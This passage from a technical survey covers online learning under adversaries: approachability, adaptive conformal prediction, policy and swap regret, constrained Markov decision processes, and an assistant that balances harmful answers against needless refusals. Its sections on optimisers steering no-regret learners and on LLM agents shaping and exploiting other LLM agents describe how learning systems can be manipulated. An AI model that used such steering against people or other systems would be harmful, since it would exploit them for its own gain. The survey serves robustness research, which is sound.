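2. A fresh inner no-regret algorithm picks the learner's actions during the epoch, trying to keep the payoff low in that direction.
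3. At the end, the learner averages the adversary's actions over the epoch and computes the payoff that the response function would have produced against this average.
4. The outer algorithm receives the difference between the actual average payoff and this target, and chooses the next direction.

Responding to the epoch's average with one fixed action would have met the target, so the inner algorithm's regret bounds how far the learner falls short within an epoch. The outer algorithm's regret bounds the error from choosing directions. Ignoring constants, the total distance is at most one over the square root of the epoch length plus one over the square root of the number of epochs. With $\sqrt T$ epochs of $\sqrt T$ rounds, each term is $T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03 after a million rounds.

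A version that may take much more computation reaches $T^{-1/3}$. If the adversary's action set has at most two dimensions, as in the assistant's game, another efficient algorithm reaches the optimal $T^{-1/2}$. It assumes that the adversary will stay within the convex hull of its past actions, and corrects itself whenever a new action falls outside. In two dimensions, the distances of these actions from the hull add up to at most order $\sqrt T$. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can reach the $T^{-1/2}$ rate in higher dimensions.

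For the assistant, the target is no better than Blackwell's, because Marinov and colleagues define the adversary's set by the actions that the learner observes. A single request is either hostile or harmless, so after one of each the hull contains every $q$ from 0 to 1. Their version that tolerates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outliers doesn't solve this, since treating the hostile 5% as outliers adds an error of order $0.05^{1/3}$, or about 0.37.

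The assistant can instead treat a batch of 1,000 requests as one round and the hostile share of the batch as the adversary's action. If 3% to 7% of the requests in every batch are hostile, the target limits both costs to about 0.065. But a million requests then make only 1,000 rounds, so even at the fastest rate the error is of order 0.03.

### Prediction sets with a target error rate

Adaptive conformal inference applies similar ideas to numerical forecasts. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand, and a grid operator wants intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Conformal inference sets the width of these intervals from the model's past errors on a calibration set. This works if the past and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but drift breaks this assumption.

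Gibbs and Candès proposed the adaptive version in 2021. It adjusts the nominal miss rate $\alpha_t$ that determines the width:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t - \gamma\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. This works like the upper estimate of harmful answers in the gradient equilibrium example: misses widen the intervals and hits narrow them.

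Summing the updates shows that the average miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by $(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(\gamma T)$. The nominal rate can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at or below 0 the interval covers every possible value and can't miss, and at or above 1 it is empty and always misses. With a target and starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the average miss rate is within $91/T$ of the target for any sequence of outcomes, which is about 0.009 after 10,000 predictions.

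Coverage alone is a weak requirement, however, because a forecaster could meet a 90% target by issuing the widest possible interval 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2025) therefore uses a vector payoff with two entries, one for misses and one for the length of the interval. The target set requires an average miss rate of at most $\alpha$ and an average length of at most some $\ell$. With a calibration set of $n$ errors, only $n+2$ interval lengths are possible. The adversary effectively chooses which of them would cover the outcome, so the game has finitely many actions.

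The strategy makes a calibrated forecast of the adversary's choice and issues the shortest interval whose forecast miss rate is at most $\alpha$. The long-run miss rate provably never exceeds $\alpha$, whatever the data, while the average interval length depends on how the data behave.

| Behaviour of the new errors | Long-run average length |
|---|---|
| Exchangeable with the calibration errors | That of the ordinary 90% conformal interval |
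| Very slightly different from the calibration errors | At most that of the ordinary 91% interval |
| Drawn from a new but fixed distribution | That of the shortest available interval with 90% coverage under the new distribution, except in borderline cases |
| Arbitrary | At most the full range |

The second row allows little drift, since the probability of any event must stay within about 0.005 of its old value in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In the last row, the random mixture of full and empty intervals achieves an average length of 90% of the full range, and no strategy could guarantee a shorter average.

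According to Principato and Stoltz, no earlier method was known to guarantee both coverage on arbitrary data and the ideal interval length on exchangeable data. In 2022, Zaffran and colleagues found, under a simplifying assumption, that the original adaptive rule produces longer intervals than necessary on exchangeable data, with an excess proportional to $\gamma$.

These are long-run theorems without finite-time rates, and the 2026 version of the paper includes no measurements of coverage or length on real data. The paper gives $T^{-1/(1+K)}$ as an achievable rate for calibrated forecasts of $K$ outcomes. With 100 calibration errors, $K$ is 101, so this factor is still about 0.87 after a million predictions. The paper suggests the algorithm of Marinov and colleagues as a faster alternative, but that algorithm would also receive individual outcomes instead of their distribution, so it would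 need batches here.

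## Opponents that react to the learner

Some opponents react to what the learner does, such as a user who rewords a refused request or an attacker who comes back after a success, whereas a drifting environment changes regardless of the learner's actions. Approachability and regret bounds both hold against opponents that react, but regret loses most of its meaning.

Blackwell's bound limits the costs the learner actually incurred, whatever the adversary's reasons for its choices. The only condition is that each round's costs depend only on that round's two actions. The adversary may use the past to decide which request to send, but the payoff table must still give the right costs for that request. Problems in which actions change later situations require the methods in the next section.

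A regret bound also holds against an adversary that reacts to the learner, but it compares the learner with an alternative that could never have happened. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can exploit this. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain action, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always plays this action loses 1 in almost every round, but every alternative also loses 1 in those rounds, so the learner's regret stays below a constant.

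### Policy regret

Policy regret uses a comparison that could have happened:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The second term is the total loss from playing $y$ in every round, with the adversary reacting to $y$. Against an oblivious adversary, this regret equals ordinary expected regret.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary punishes one early action forever. Suppose that each request to the assistant is either an empty message, which causes no loss whether it answers or refuses, or one of the mixed requests from the previous section, which causes one unit of loss either way. The first request is an empty message. If the assistant answers it, every later request is mixed, and if it refuses, every later request is empty.

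An assistant that answers the first request with probability 1/2 has an expected total loss of $(T-1)/2$, or about half a million over a million rounds. Always refusing would have incurred no loss, so the assistant's policy regret is also $(T-1)/2$. Its ordinary regret is zero, because both actions incur the same loss in every round. Refusing the first request more often doesn't help in general, because an adversary that knows the algorithm can punish refusal instead.

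Blackwell's guarantee still holds when the opponent reacts to the learner. When requests may be hostile, harmless, mixed or empty, the lowest limit the assistant can guarantee for both costs is 1/2, and it can meet this limit by answering each request with probability 1/2. But even when the assistant meets the limit, a different first move might have brought both costs to zero.

The impossibility result requires an adversary with unbounded memory. If each loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions, Arora and colleagues can convert any low-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret. The learner divides the run into blocks longer than $m$ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and gives the algorithm only the block's average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, each loss depends only on the repeated action, so it is the same as if the learner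 had always played that action.

For an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$, blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds give policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the average policy regret is about 0.01 per round, compared with 0.001 for the algorithm's original regret. The learner doesn't need to know $m$, but the bound grows in proportion to $m+1$, so it gives no useful guarantee against an attacker who keeps every prompt that ever worked.

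### Exploiting a no-regret learner

An opponent with its own goals can also steer the learner. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study an "optimiser" that knows its opponent runs a no-regret algorithm. They compare its average gain with the Stackelberg value, the most it could get in a single round by announcing a mixed action and letting the learner choose the best reply. If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret algorithm. Against many common algorithms, it can sometimes get more.

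The game below is their example, with 0.1 in place of a payoff that they shrink as the run gets longer. Each cell gives the optimiser's gain and then the learner's, and larger numbers are better here.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimiser announces Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner replies with Middle. If it announces Bottom with probability 1/2 or less, it gets at most 0 on average even when the learner replies with Right.

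Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total gain so far, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser's total gain | Learner's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

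Middle would have been the best reply in the last 450 rounds, but it lost 500 in the first half, and its total doesn't catch up until the end of the run. The optimiser gains 0.9 per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. The learner finishes with a total of 0, the same as if it had always played Middle or always played Right, so its regret is zero.

Always following the leader isn't a no-regret algorithm in general, but many no-regret algorithms behave similarly once one action is far enough ahead. Deng and colleagues call these algorithms, which include multiplicative weights, mean-based. Against multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.001, this optimiser would get about 0.88 per round over a million rounds.

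The optimiser has to know the learner's payoffs to plan this. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that if the optimiser knows only that the payoffs are one of two candidates, no strategy secures the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner in both cases. The paper also cites a 2023 result that an optimiser can learn to steer learners that have low regret on every interval. The same interval guarantees that help a learner deal with drift can therefore make it easier to steer.

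The exploitation doesn't break the learner's guarantees, since an average gain of 0 is the most it could have guaranteed against a hostile opponent. If the optimiser's gain is itself a harm, such as money obtained by fraud, the operator can include it in the vector payoff. In this game, the learner can keep its own average gain at 0 or more and the optimiser's at 0 or less. The learner's best reply to any mixed action of the optimiser achieves both, so the target set is response-satisfiable. Because the set is also convex, it is approachable. The operator needs to know the optimiser's payoffs to do this, and often won't.

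### Swap regret

Swap regret limits the optimiser's gain without that knowledge. It compares the learner with rules that replace each action by another wherever the learner played it. If $b_t$ is the learner's action, $a_t$ the opponent's and $u$ the learner's gain, then

$$\text{SwapRegret}_T = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\pi(b_t),a_t)-u(b_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained 450, so swap regret is 0.45 per round even though ordinary regret is zero.

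Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose swap regret is sublinear. Let $\alpha$ be the optimiser's average mixed action over the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$. If the learner couldn't have gained by replacing $b$ with another action in those rounds, then $b$ is a best reply to $\alpha$. The optimiser could have announced $\alpha$ and received the reply $b$, so its average gain over those rounds is at most the Stackelberg value. This bound holds for each of the learner's actions, so it also holds for the whole run.

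Ordinary no-regret algorithms prevent this kind of exploitation in constant-sum games and whenever the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only new rule is to exchange them, and the gain from doing so is the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second. An assistant that uses one of these algorithms to minimise a single loss by choosing between answering and refusing is therefore safe from such exploitation.

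Approachability gives a no-swap-regret algorithm for any finite number of actions. The gain from a replacement rule is the sum of the gains from its individual replacements, so the learner needs only one constraint for each ordered pair of actions. With 10 actions, that is 90 constraints instead of one for each of the $10^{10}$ rules counted earlier. A learner who knew the opponent's mixed action could meet every constraint by playing a best reply. In Fishelson and Mohri's geometric description of the target set, swap regret is zero or less exactly when the average joint play is a mixture of pairs, each made up of a mixed action of the opponent and a best reply to it.

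Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, extend this approach to learners that choose a point $p$ from a convex set in $d$ dimensions, such as a division of a budget. The loss is $\langle \ell,p\rangle$, and the permitted replacements are the linear maps, with a possible shift, that keep every point inside the set. The vector payoff lists every product of a coordinate of $\ell$ with a coordinate of $p$, followed by $\ell$ itself. The target set is the convex hull of the payoffs in which $p$ is the best reply to $\ell$. The algorithm keeps a running sum $U$ of the differences between actual and target payoffs, and each round has four steps:

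1. Treat the payoff weighted by $U$ as a zero-sum game, and find the learner's optimal point $p_t$ and the adversary's optimal loss $\ell^*_t$.
2. Play $p_t$ and observe the actual loss $\ell_t$.
3. Set this round's target to the payoff from playing the best reply to $\ell^*_t$ against $\ell^*_t$.
4. Add the actual payoff minus the target to $U$.

By the minimax theorem, the actual payoff weighted by $U$ is at most the value of the game, and the target weighted by $U$ is at least that value. Each new difference, payoff minus target, therefore has an inner product with $U$ of at most zero, as in Blackwell's proof. The length of $U$ then grows at most like $\sqrt T$, and the algorithm does not need to project onto the target set.

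The regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in general once $T$ is at least of order $d^4$. The only earlier efficient algorithm for general convex sets had a bound of at least order $d^4\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 times larger for $d=10$, ignoring constants. The new algorithm must first reshape the convex set, which may be slow. For a finite list of $d$ actions, Blum and Mansour's 2007 algorithm has a smaller bound, of order $\sqrt{Td\log d}$.

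The new algorithm also controls profile swap regret. Work from 2025 showed that, in this more general setting, having no profile swap regret is equivalent to being safe from manipulation by an optimiser.

### Calibrated followers and public forecasts

A learner can also limit exploitation by replying to calibrated forecasts. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) study a follower that can't see the leader's mixed action, so it forecasts the action and plays the best reply to its forecast. The forecasts need to match the leader's behaviour only on average over the rounds in which the follower gave the same reply.

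The follower's reply is then nearly a best reply to what the leader actually did in those rounds, so the argument for swap regret applies, and calibration limits the leader to at most the Stackelberg value in the long run. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that the leader can reach this value without knowing the follower's payoffs. The leader tests different mixed actions, then commits to one for which small forecast errors wouldn't change the follower's reply. This may take a very long time, because the bound on the leader's shortfall includes a term of order $T^{-1/14}\log T$, which is still above 1 after a million rounds if we ignore constants.

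In this model, the leader chooses without seeing the current forecast. Publishing the forecast first can remove the protection. Suppose the assistant answers when its forecast of a hostile request is below 1/2 and refuses otherwise, and the adversary gains 1 from every error. The Stackelberg value is 1/2, which the adversary gets by making half of all requests hostile. If the adversary sees each forecast first, it can cause an error in every round, as it could against a deterministic forecaster. Randomising the forecast doesn't help if the adversary sees the drawn forecast before choosing the request.

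Smooth calibration is still possible when forecasts are public, because the deterministic forecaster described earlier doesn't rely on secrecy. An assistant that answers with probability $1-\hat q$ therefore keeps its earlier guarantee, as long as its random draw stays private.

### Language-model agents in games

Experiments on language models test some of these weaknesses, though most don't measure regret over long runs. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models of that period the past losses in each round and asked for a mixed action. Regret usually grew sublinearly, including in repeated games between models. The most relevant exception involved an adaptive adversary that assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the model had made more likely, and 0 to the other. Over 20 repetitions, the statistical tests couldn't rule out linear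 regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

Training can reduce a language model's regret. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own lowest-regret runs, including the reasoning the models had written. This improved decisions in models ranging from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o mini, on tasks with full feedback, partial feedback and changing rewards. What a model learns also depends on the kind of regret used in training. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) studies a single attention layer, not a full language model. It shows that training on ordinary regret can produce smoothed fictitious play, which chooses actions by their past totals and so resembles the exploitable learners above, while training on swap regret recovers Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

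Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested directly whether one learning agent can exploit another. Two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, played repeated two-action games. One was an ordinary learner that updated its weights by reinforcement learning after each 20-round episode. The other, the "shaper", saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for influencing the learner's updates. The table shows average rewards per round after training, over five random seeds for the shaper.

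| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The most telling case is Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which choosing heads half of the time guarantees an average of 0, so a no-regret learner can't keep losing almost every round. The opponent lost 0.99 per round, so its learning method lacked this guarantee, which is a more basic weakness than that of mean-based algorithms. An ordinary learner given the extra history did not produce the same effect. Shaping also helped both players in Stag Hunt, where they do best by cooperating, and raised their average rewards from 1.30 to 3.96.

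Other tests measure exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain above the game's value by playing the best reply to the model's strategy. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning used solved games with two or three actions per player. On unseen games with five to seven actions per player, it raised the share with exploitability below 0.10 from 2% to 61%. With 12 actions, the share was only 7%.

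The strongest models do much better in one-off games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 40,000 matches between 12 models on 50 newly generated betting games. GPT-6 Astra was strongest, at an estimated 0.72 chips per game above the average model. Claude Fable 5.1 was at 0.45, and Llama-3.3-70b came last at −2.56. On 27 games with known equilibria, frontier models achieved the equilibrium value, while weaker models lost to equilibrium play.

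Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so the tournament doesn't test whether an opponent could learn to exploit a model over many rounds. A model that breaks even against equilibrium play could still be exploitable, because equilibrium play doesn't adapt to its opponent, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

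## Meeting constraints with policies in Markov decision processes

Blackwell's theorem requires each round's costs to depend only on that round's two actions. Conversations don't meet this requirement, because an answer now can lead to a riskier request later. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which each action affects both the current costs and the next situation.

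### States and policies

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode begins in a starting state and ends when it reaches a final state or a maximum number of steps, called the horizon.

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, attach a vector of measurements $z_i$ to each step $i$, such as the distance travelled and whether a vehicle crashed. A policy's long-term measurement is

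$$\bar z(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i z_i \;\Big|\; \pi\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less. The problem is to find a policy whose long-term measurement lies in a convex target set. In the more common constrained Markov decision process, the target consists of separate limits on several costs, and the learner also maximises a reward.

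Suppose a fifth of the assistant's users are hostile, and the assistant can't tell which. A hostile user first makes a harmless request, then asks for something dangerous in a follow-up. Half of the harmless users also send a follow-up. Answering a hostile follow-up does one unit of harm. Refusing a harmless user counts as one needless refusal, and any refusal ends the conversation.

| Policy | Average harm per conversation | Average needless refusals |
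|---|---|---|
| Answer both requests | 0.2 | 0 |
| Answer the first, refuse the follow-up | 0 | 0.4 |
| Refuse the first | 0 | 0.8 |

Answering the first request does no harm by itself, but it leads to follow-up requests, a third of which are hostile. The assistant therefore has to judge its first answer partly by what comes after it.

If the limits are 0.1 on harm and 0.25 on needless refusal, none of the three policies meets both, but a mixed policy can. It picks one policy at random before each conversation and follows it until the end. Picking each of the first two policies half of the time gives an average of 0.1 for harm and 0.2 for needless refusal.

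If we treat each episode as one round and each policy as one action, we have an ordinary repeated game again, but with too many actions to list. With 100 states and two actions in each state, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) policies that never randomise. Practical methods therefore search for good policies with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error.

### Processes that never restart

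In *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, Mannor and Shimkin (2004) study a process without episodes, in which an adversary also acts at every step and influences both the payoffs and the transitions. They build on Shimkin and Shwartz's 1993 extension of Blackwell's theorem.

The approach needs a reference state that the process keeps returning to. The expected squared time until the next visit must be bounded, whatever the starting state and whatever the two sides do. With finitely many states, this holds if the process can reach the reference state from every state under every pair of fixed, deterministic policies.

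When the learner knows the transitions, it follows a version of the projection strategy:

1. At each visit to the reference state, compute the average payoff so far.
2. If the average is outside the target set, find the direction to the nearest point of the set.
3. Until the next visit, play the policy that is optimal in the zero-sum game whose payoff is the weighted sum in that direction.

The stretch between two visits replaces the single round in Blackwell's proof. The relevant payoff is the expected total over the stretch divided by its expected length. A convex target set is again approachable exactly when, for each fixed policy of the adversary, the learner has some mixture of policies that would meet the target.

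When the transitions are unknown, the learner must learn these policies while acting. One of Mannor and Shimkin's two algorithms keeps a separate reinforcement learner for each direction in a finite grid. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the target with $k$ objectives may require a grid with on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^k$ directions. The other algorithm works on one direction at a time, holding it fixed long enough to learn a good policy for it.

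In practice, a coarse grid may be enough. Mannor and Shimkin used ten directions to control a queue with room for nine messages. The learner's goal was to keep the queue short while keeping its average service rate within a limit. When they lowered this limit from 0.75 to 0.55, the algorithm's estimate of the best achievable average queue length, over ten million steps, rose from about 1.0 to 2.1 messages. This test had no adversary. In another test, a simulated adversary controlled the weather around a greenhouse, and nine directions were enough to bring the average temperature and humidity to the edge of the target set.

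The recurrence assumption rules out permanent damage, such as a password leak, after which the process can't return to a state in which the password is secret. Mannor and Shimkin note that exact conditions for approachability are extremely hard to obtain without recurrence, because what a player can guarantee then depends on the starting state.

### ApproPO

Episodes avoid the need for recurrence, since the process restarts after each one. Miryoosefi and colleagues use this setting for ApproPO, short for "approachability-based policy optimization". The algorithm is the earlier reduction to regret minimisation, with a reinforcement learner choosing the replies. In each of $T$ rounds, it does the following:

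1. It chooses a list of multipliers $\lambda_t$ by online gradient descent.
2. It turns the measurements into a single reward, $-\langle\lambda_t, z_i\rangle$ at each step.
3. It calls a best-response oracle, which is any reinforcement learning method that returns a policy $\pi_t$ with nearly the highest expected total reward.
4. It estimates the long-term measurement of $\pi_t$ by running the policy and averaging the results.
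5. It adds a small multiple of this estimate to the multipliers and projects the result back onto the allowed set.

At the end, it returns the mixed policy that picks each of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ with equal probability.

In the conversation example, each measurement is an excess, the cost minus its limit. Both multipliers start at 0.2, and the step size is 0.5.

| Round | Multipliers (harm, refusal) | Weighted cost of answering both | Weighted cost of refusing the follow-up | Policy chosen |
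|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.080 | Answer both |
| 2 | 0.250, 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.030 | Refuse the follow-up |
| 3 | 0.200, 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.060 | Answer both |
| 4 | 0.250, 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.010 | Refuse the follow-up |

The weighted costs leave out the limits because the limits add the same amount to every policy's cost. Refusing the first request always has twice the weighted cost of refusing the follow-up, so the oracle never picks it. After four rounds, the mixed policy uses each of the other two policies half the time and meets both limits. The last round's policy would not meet both on its own, because its average needless refusal is 0.4.

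For a target set that is a convex cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the returned policy $\bar\mu$ satisfies

$$\text{dist}(\bar z(\bar\mu), C) \;\le\; \min_{\mu}\,\text{dist}(\bar z(\mu), C) \;+\; \frac{\frac{B}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt T} \;+\; \varepsilon_0 \;+\; 2\varepsilon_1.$$

The first term on the right is the smallest distance that any mixed policy can achieve, which is zero if the constraints are feasible. $B$ is the largest possible length of a single step's measurement vector, so $B/(1-\gamma)$ bounds the length of a long-term measurement. The oracle's policy may fall short of the best total reward by up to $\varepsilon_0$, and the estimate in step 4 may be off by up to $\varepsilon_1$.

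The bound comes from comparing the oracle's policy with the mixed policy that achieves the smallest possible distance, $v$. For any allowed multipliers, the mixed policy has a weighted measurement of at most $v$. The oracle's policy is at most $\varepsilon_0$ worse, so the weighted measurement in each round is at most $v+\varepsilon_0$. As in the earlier reduction, low regret then keeps the distance close to this level. The estimation error enters twice because the algorithm uses estimates both to score its own multipliers and to compare them with fixed ones. The published proof assumes the allowed multipliers are at most 1 apart, which isn't always true, but the bound still holds if the algorithm's multipliers start at zero.

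Only the term with $\sqrt T$ shrinks with more rounds, so the oracle has to be accurate, which is hard to achieve with neural networks. With $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, reducing this term to 0.05 also takes about four million calls to the oracle, each of which may train a policy. The factor of 100 from discounting is pessimistic if the measured events are rare. If a long-term measurement is never longer than 1, 400 calls are enough by the same proof.

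A general bounded convex target set needs the extra constant coordinate from the earlier reduction, which multiplies the bound by $1+\delta$ and increases the constant in the $\sqrt T$ term. If the operator only wants a feasible policy, the oracle can be weaker and need only find a policy whose total reward is at worst slightly below zero. If it can't find one, the algorithm reports that the constraints are infeasible. To maximise a reward as well, the operator can search for the highest reward level that remains feasible.

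### The Mars rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested the feasibility version on a small grid in which a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. An episode ended at a rock, at the goal or after 300 steps, and a random move replaced the rover's chosen move 5% of the time. The discounted probability of a crash had to be at most 0.2. The total reward, which included a small penalty for each step, had to be at least −0.17.

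For comparison, the researchers ran RCPO (reward constrained policy optimization), a 2019 method by Tessler and colleagues that also adjusts multipliers but maximises reward under separate limits. They tuned the outer learning rate for each method, and both methods trained small two-layer networks with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the crash limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after a similar amount of experience, about 8,000 steps. The researchers had set the reward threshold slightly below RCPO's final reward, so the experiment shows that ApproPO can match a known result but doesn't show that it finds better policies.

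ApproPO could also enforce a constraint that RCPO can't express. The researchers required the rover to spread out its visits, so that the vector of visit probabilities was within a distance of 0.12 from a uniform distribution over the upper-right half of the grid. This raised the number of measurements from two to 66. ApproPO met this constraint along with the other two, and its routes covered visibly more of the grid.

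The process in the theorem follows fixed rules, as the rover's world did. The algorithm controls the multipliers, even though they may move like an adversary in the proof. The bound therefore does not cover an environment that responds or changes. If half of the assistant's users became hostile after training, its mixed policy would cause average harm of 0.25, above the limit of 0.1.

### Markov games with several costs

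A Markov game adds an adversary whose actions affect both the costs and the next state. In *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021) prove a finite-time version of Blackwell's guarantee for such games with episodes of $H$ steps. Their learner doesn't know the transition function, but it sees the adversary's actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and both players' actions.

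Before each episode, the learner takes the direction from the target set to its average total cost so far and weights the costs accordingly. It then plans backwards from the last step, solving a small zero-sum game in every state with its current estimates of the transitions. To encourage exploration, it treats rarely tried combinations of actions as cheaper than its data suggest. If the target set passes Blackwell's half-space test, with policies in place of actions, then after $K$ episodes the distance to it is at most of order

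$$\sqrt{\frac{\min\{d,S\}\,d\,H^4\,S\,A\,B}{K}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of costs, $S$ the number of states, and $A$ and $B$ the numbers of actions available to the learner and the adversary.

The rate is still $1/\sqrt K$, but the constant can be very large. With two costs, 100 states, ten steps and two actions on each side, the bound after a million episodes is about 4, ignoring numerical constants and logarithms. Each cost can total at most 10 per episode, so a bound of 4 is weak. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 64 million episodes.

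The algorithm also works if the limits can't all be met. If expanding the target set by $\delta$ would make it approachable, the average ends up within $\delta$ of the original set, and the learner doesn't need to know $\delta$. Yu and colleagues decided against competing with the best response in hindsight because it is computationally infeasible in Markov games, even with a single cost.

### Constraints that change between episodes

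An adversary might control the constraint costs directly while the transitions stay fixed. This case includes the repeated game with a single state, so the reward-in-hindsight is still unattainable in general.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* gives a single algorithm for both random and adversarial constraints. Rewards may be adversarial in either case, and the learner sees only the rewards and costs of the state-action pairs it visits.

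| Over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors | Constraints drawn from a fixed distribution | Adversarial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Within order $\sqrt T$ of the best policy that meets the constraints in expectation | Within order $\sqrt T$ of a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained reward |
| Cumulative violation | Order $\sqrt T$ | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| Positive violation | Order $\sqrt T$ | No bound |

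The margin $\rho$ must hold in every episode and at every state and action that some safe policy uses, not just on average over an episode. The guaranteed fraction is the same as in the single-state problem. The bounds on violation don't require a margin.

The algorithm handles both cases by changing how it estimates the costs. While the observed total violation is small, it uses the plain average of past observations, which suits a fixed distribution. If the violation grows past a threshold of order $\sqrt t$ after $t$ episodes, the algorithm gives more weight to recent observations so its estimates follow the changing constraints.

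### Why changing transitions are harder

Many of these algorithms rely on occupancy measures, which give the probability of visiting each state and taking each action there at each step. An episode's expected cost is a weighted sum of these probabilities. If the transitions are fixed, the achievable occupancy measures form a fixed convex set, and a no-regret algorithm can choose among them. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) explain in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that adversarial transitions remove this structure. By changing the transitions at a single step, an adversary can make the same policy reach a state almost always in one episode and almost never in the next.

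The resulting problem can be statistically hard, meaning that a learner needs an enormous number of episodes however much computing power it has. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves this with a process like a combination lock. Each step has two states, one for being on track and one for having made a mistake, and only the correct sequence of $H$ actions earns a slightly higher reward. The adversary changes which state is which from episode to episode, so the learner can't tell from the states whether its latest action was right. Learning the sequence is then as hard as finding the best of $2^H$ slot machines, or about a million for 20 steps. The same sequence is best in every episode, so even competing with one fixed policy is this hard.

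More information helps, but leaves a computational problem. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, assume that the learner sees the full transition function after each round, that the adversary is oblivious, and that the process forgets its past quickly under every policy. Over $T$ rounds, the expected regret against any policy in a class $\Pi$ is at most

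$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log|\Pi|} + \log|\Pi|,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\tau$ measures how slowly the process forgets. The learner puts exponential weights on the policies but switches between them only rarely, which gives the distribution of states time to settle after each switch.

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies, but the algorithm has to store a weight for each one, which is impossible for $2^{100}$ policies and practical only for a short list. In the later conference version, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm for the general problem would also solve learning parity with noise. In that problem, the learner has to find a hidden set of bits from data on whether their sum is odd or even, when some of the data are wrong. The problem is hard enough that cryptographers have built encryption schemes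 on it.

Schlisselberg and colleagues limit the damage by assuming that the adversary controls the transitions at only $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode, as when a network has one vulnerable router. Their learner keeps a separate record for each possible outcome of the adversarial steps. Given such an outcome, the probabilities at the other steps stay the same from one episode to the next. If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the regret over $K$ episodes against policies that look only at the current state is of order

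$$\sqrt{H^2 K S^3 A^{\Lambda+1}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With two actions, 20 steps and two adversarial steps, the exponential factor under the root is 8, whereas the combination lock's is about a million. If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, a modified method still has sublinear regret, but it grows like $K^{2/3}$.

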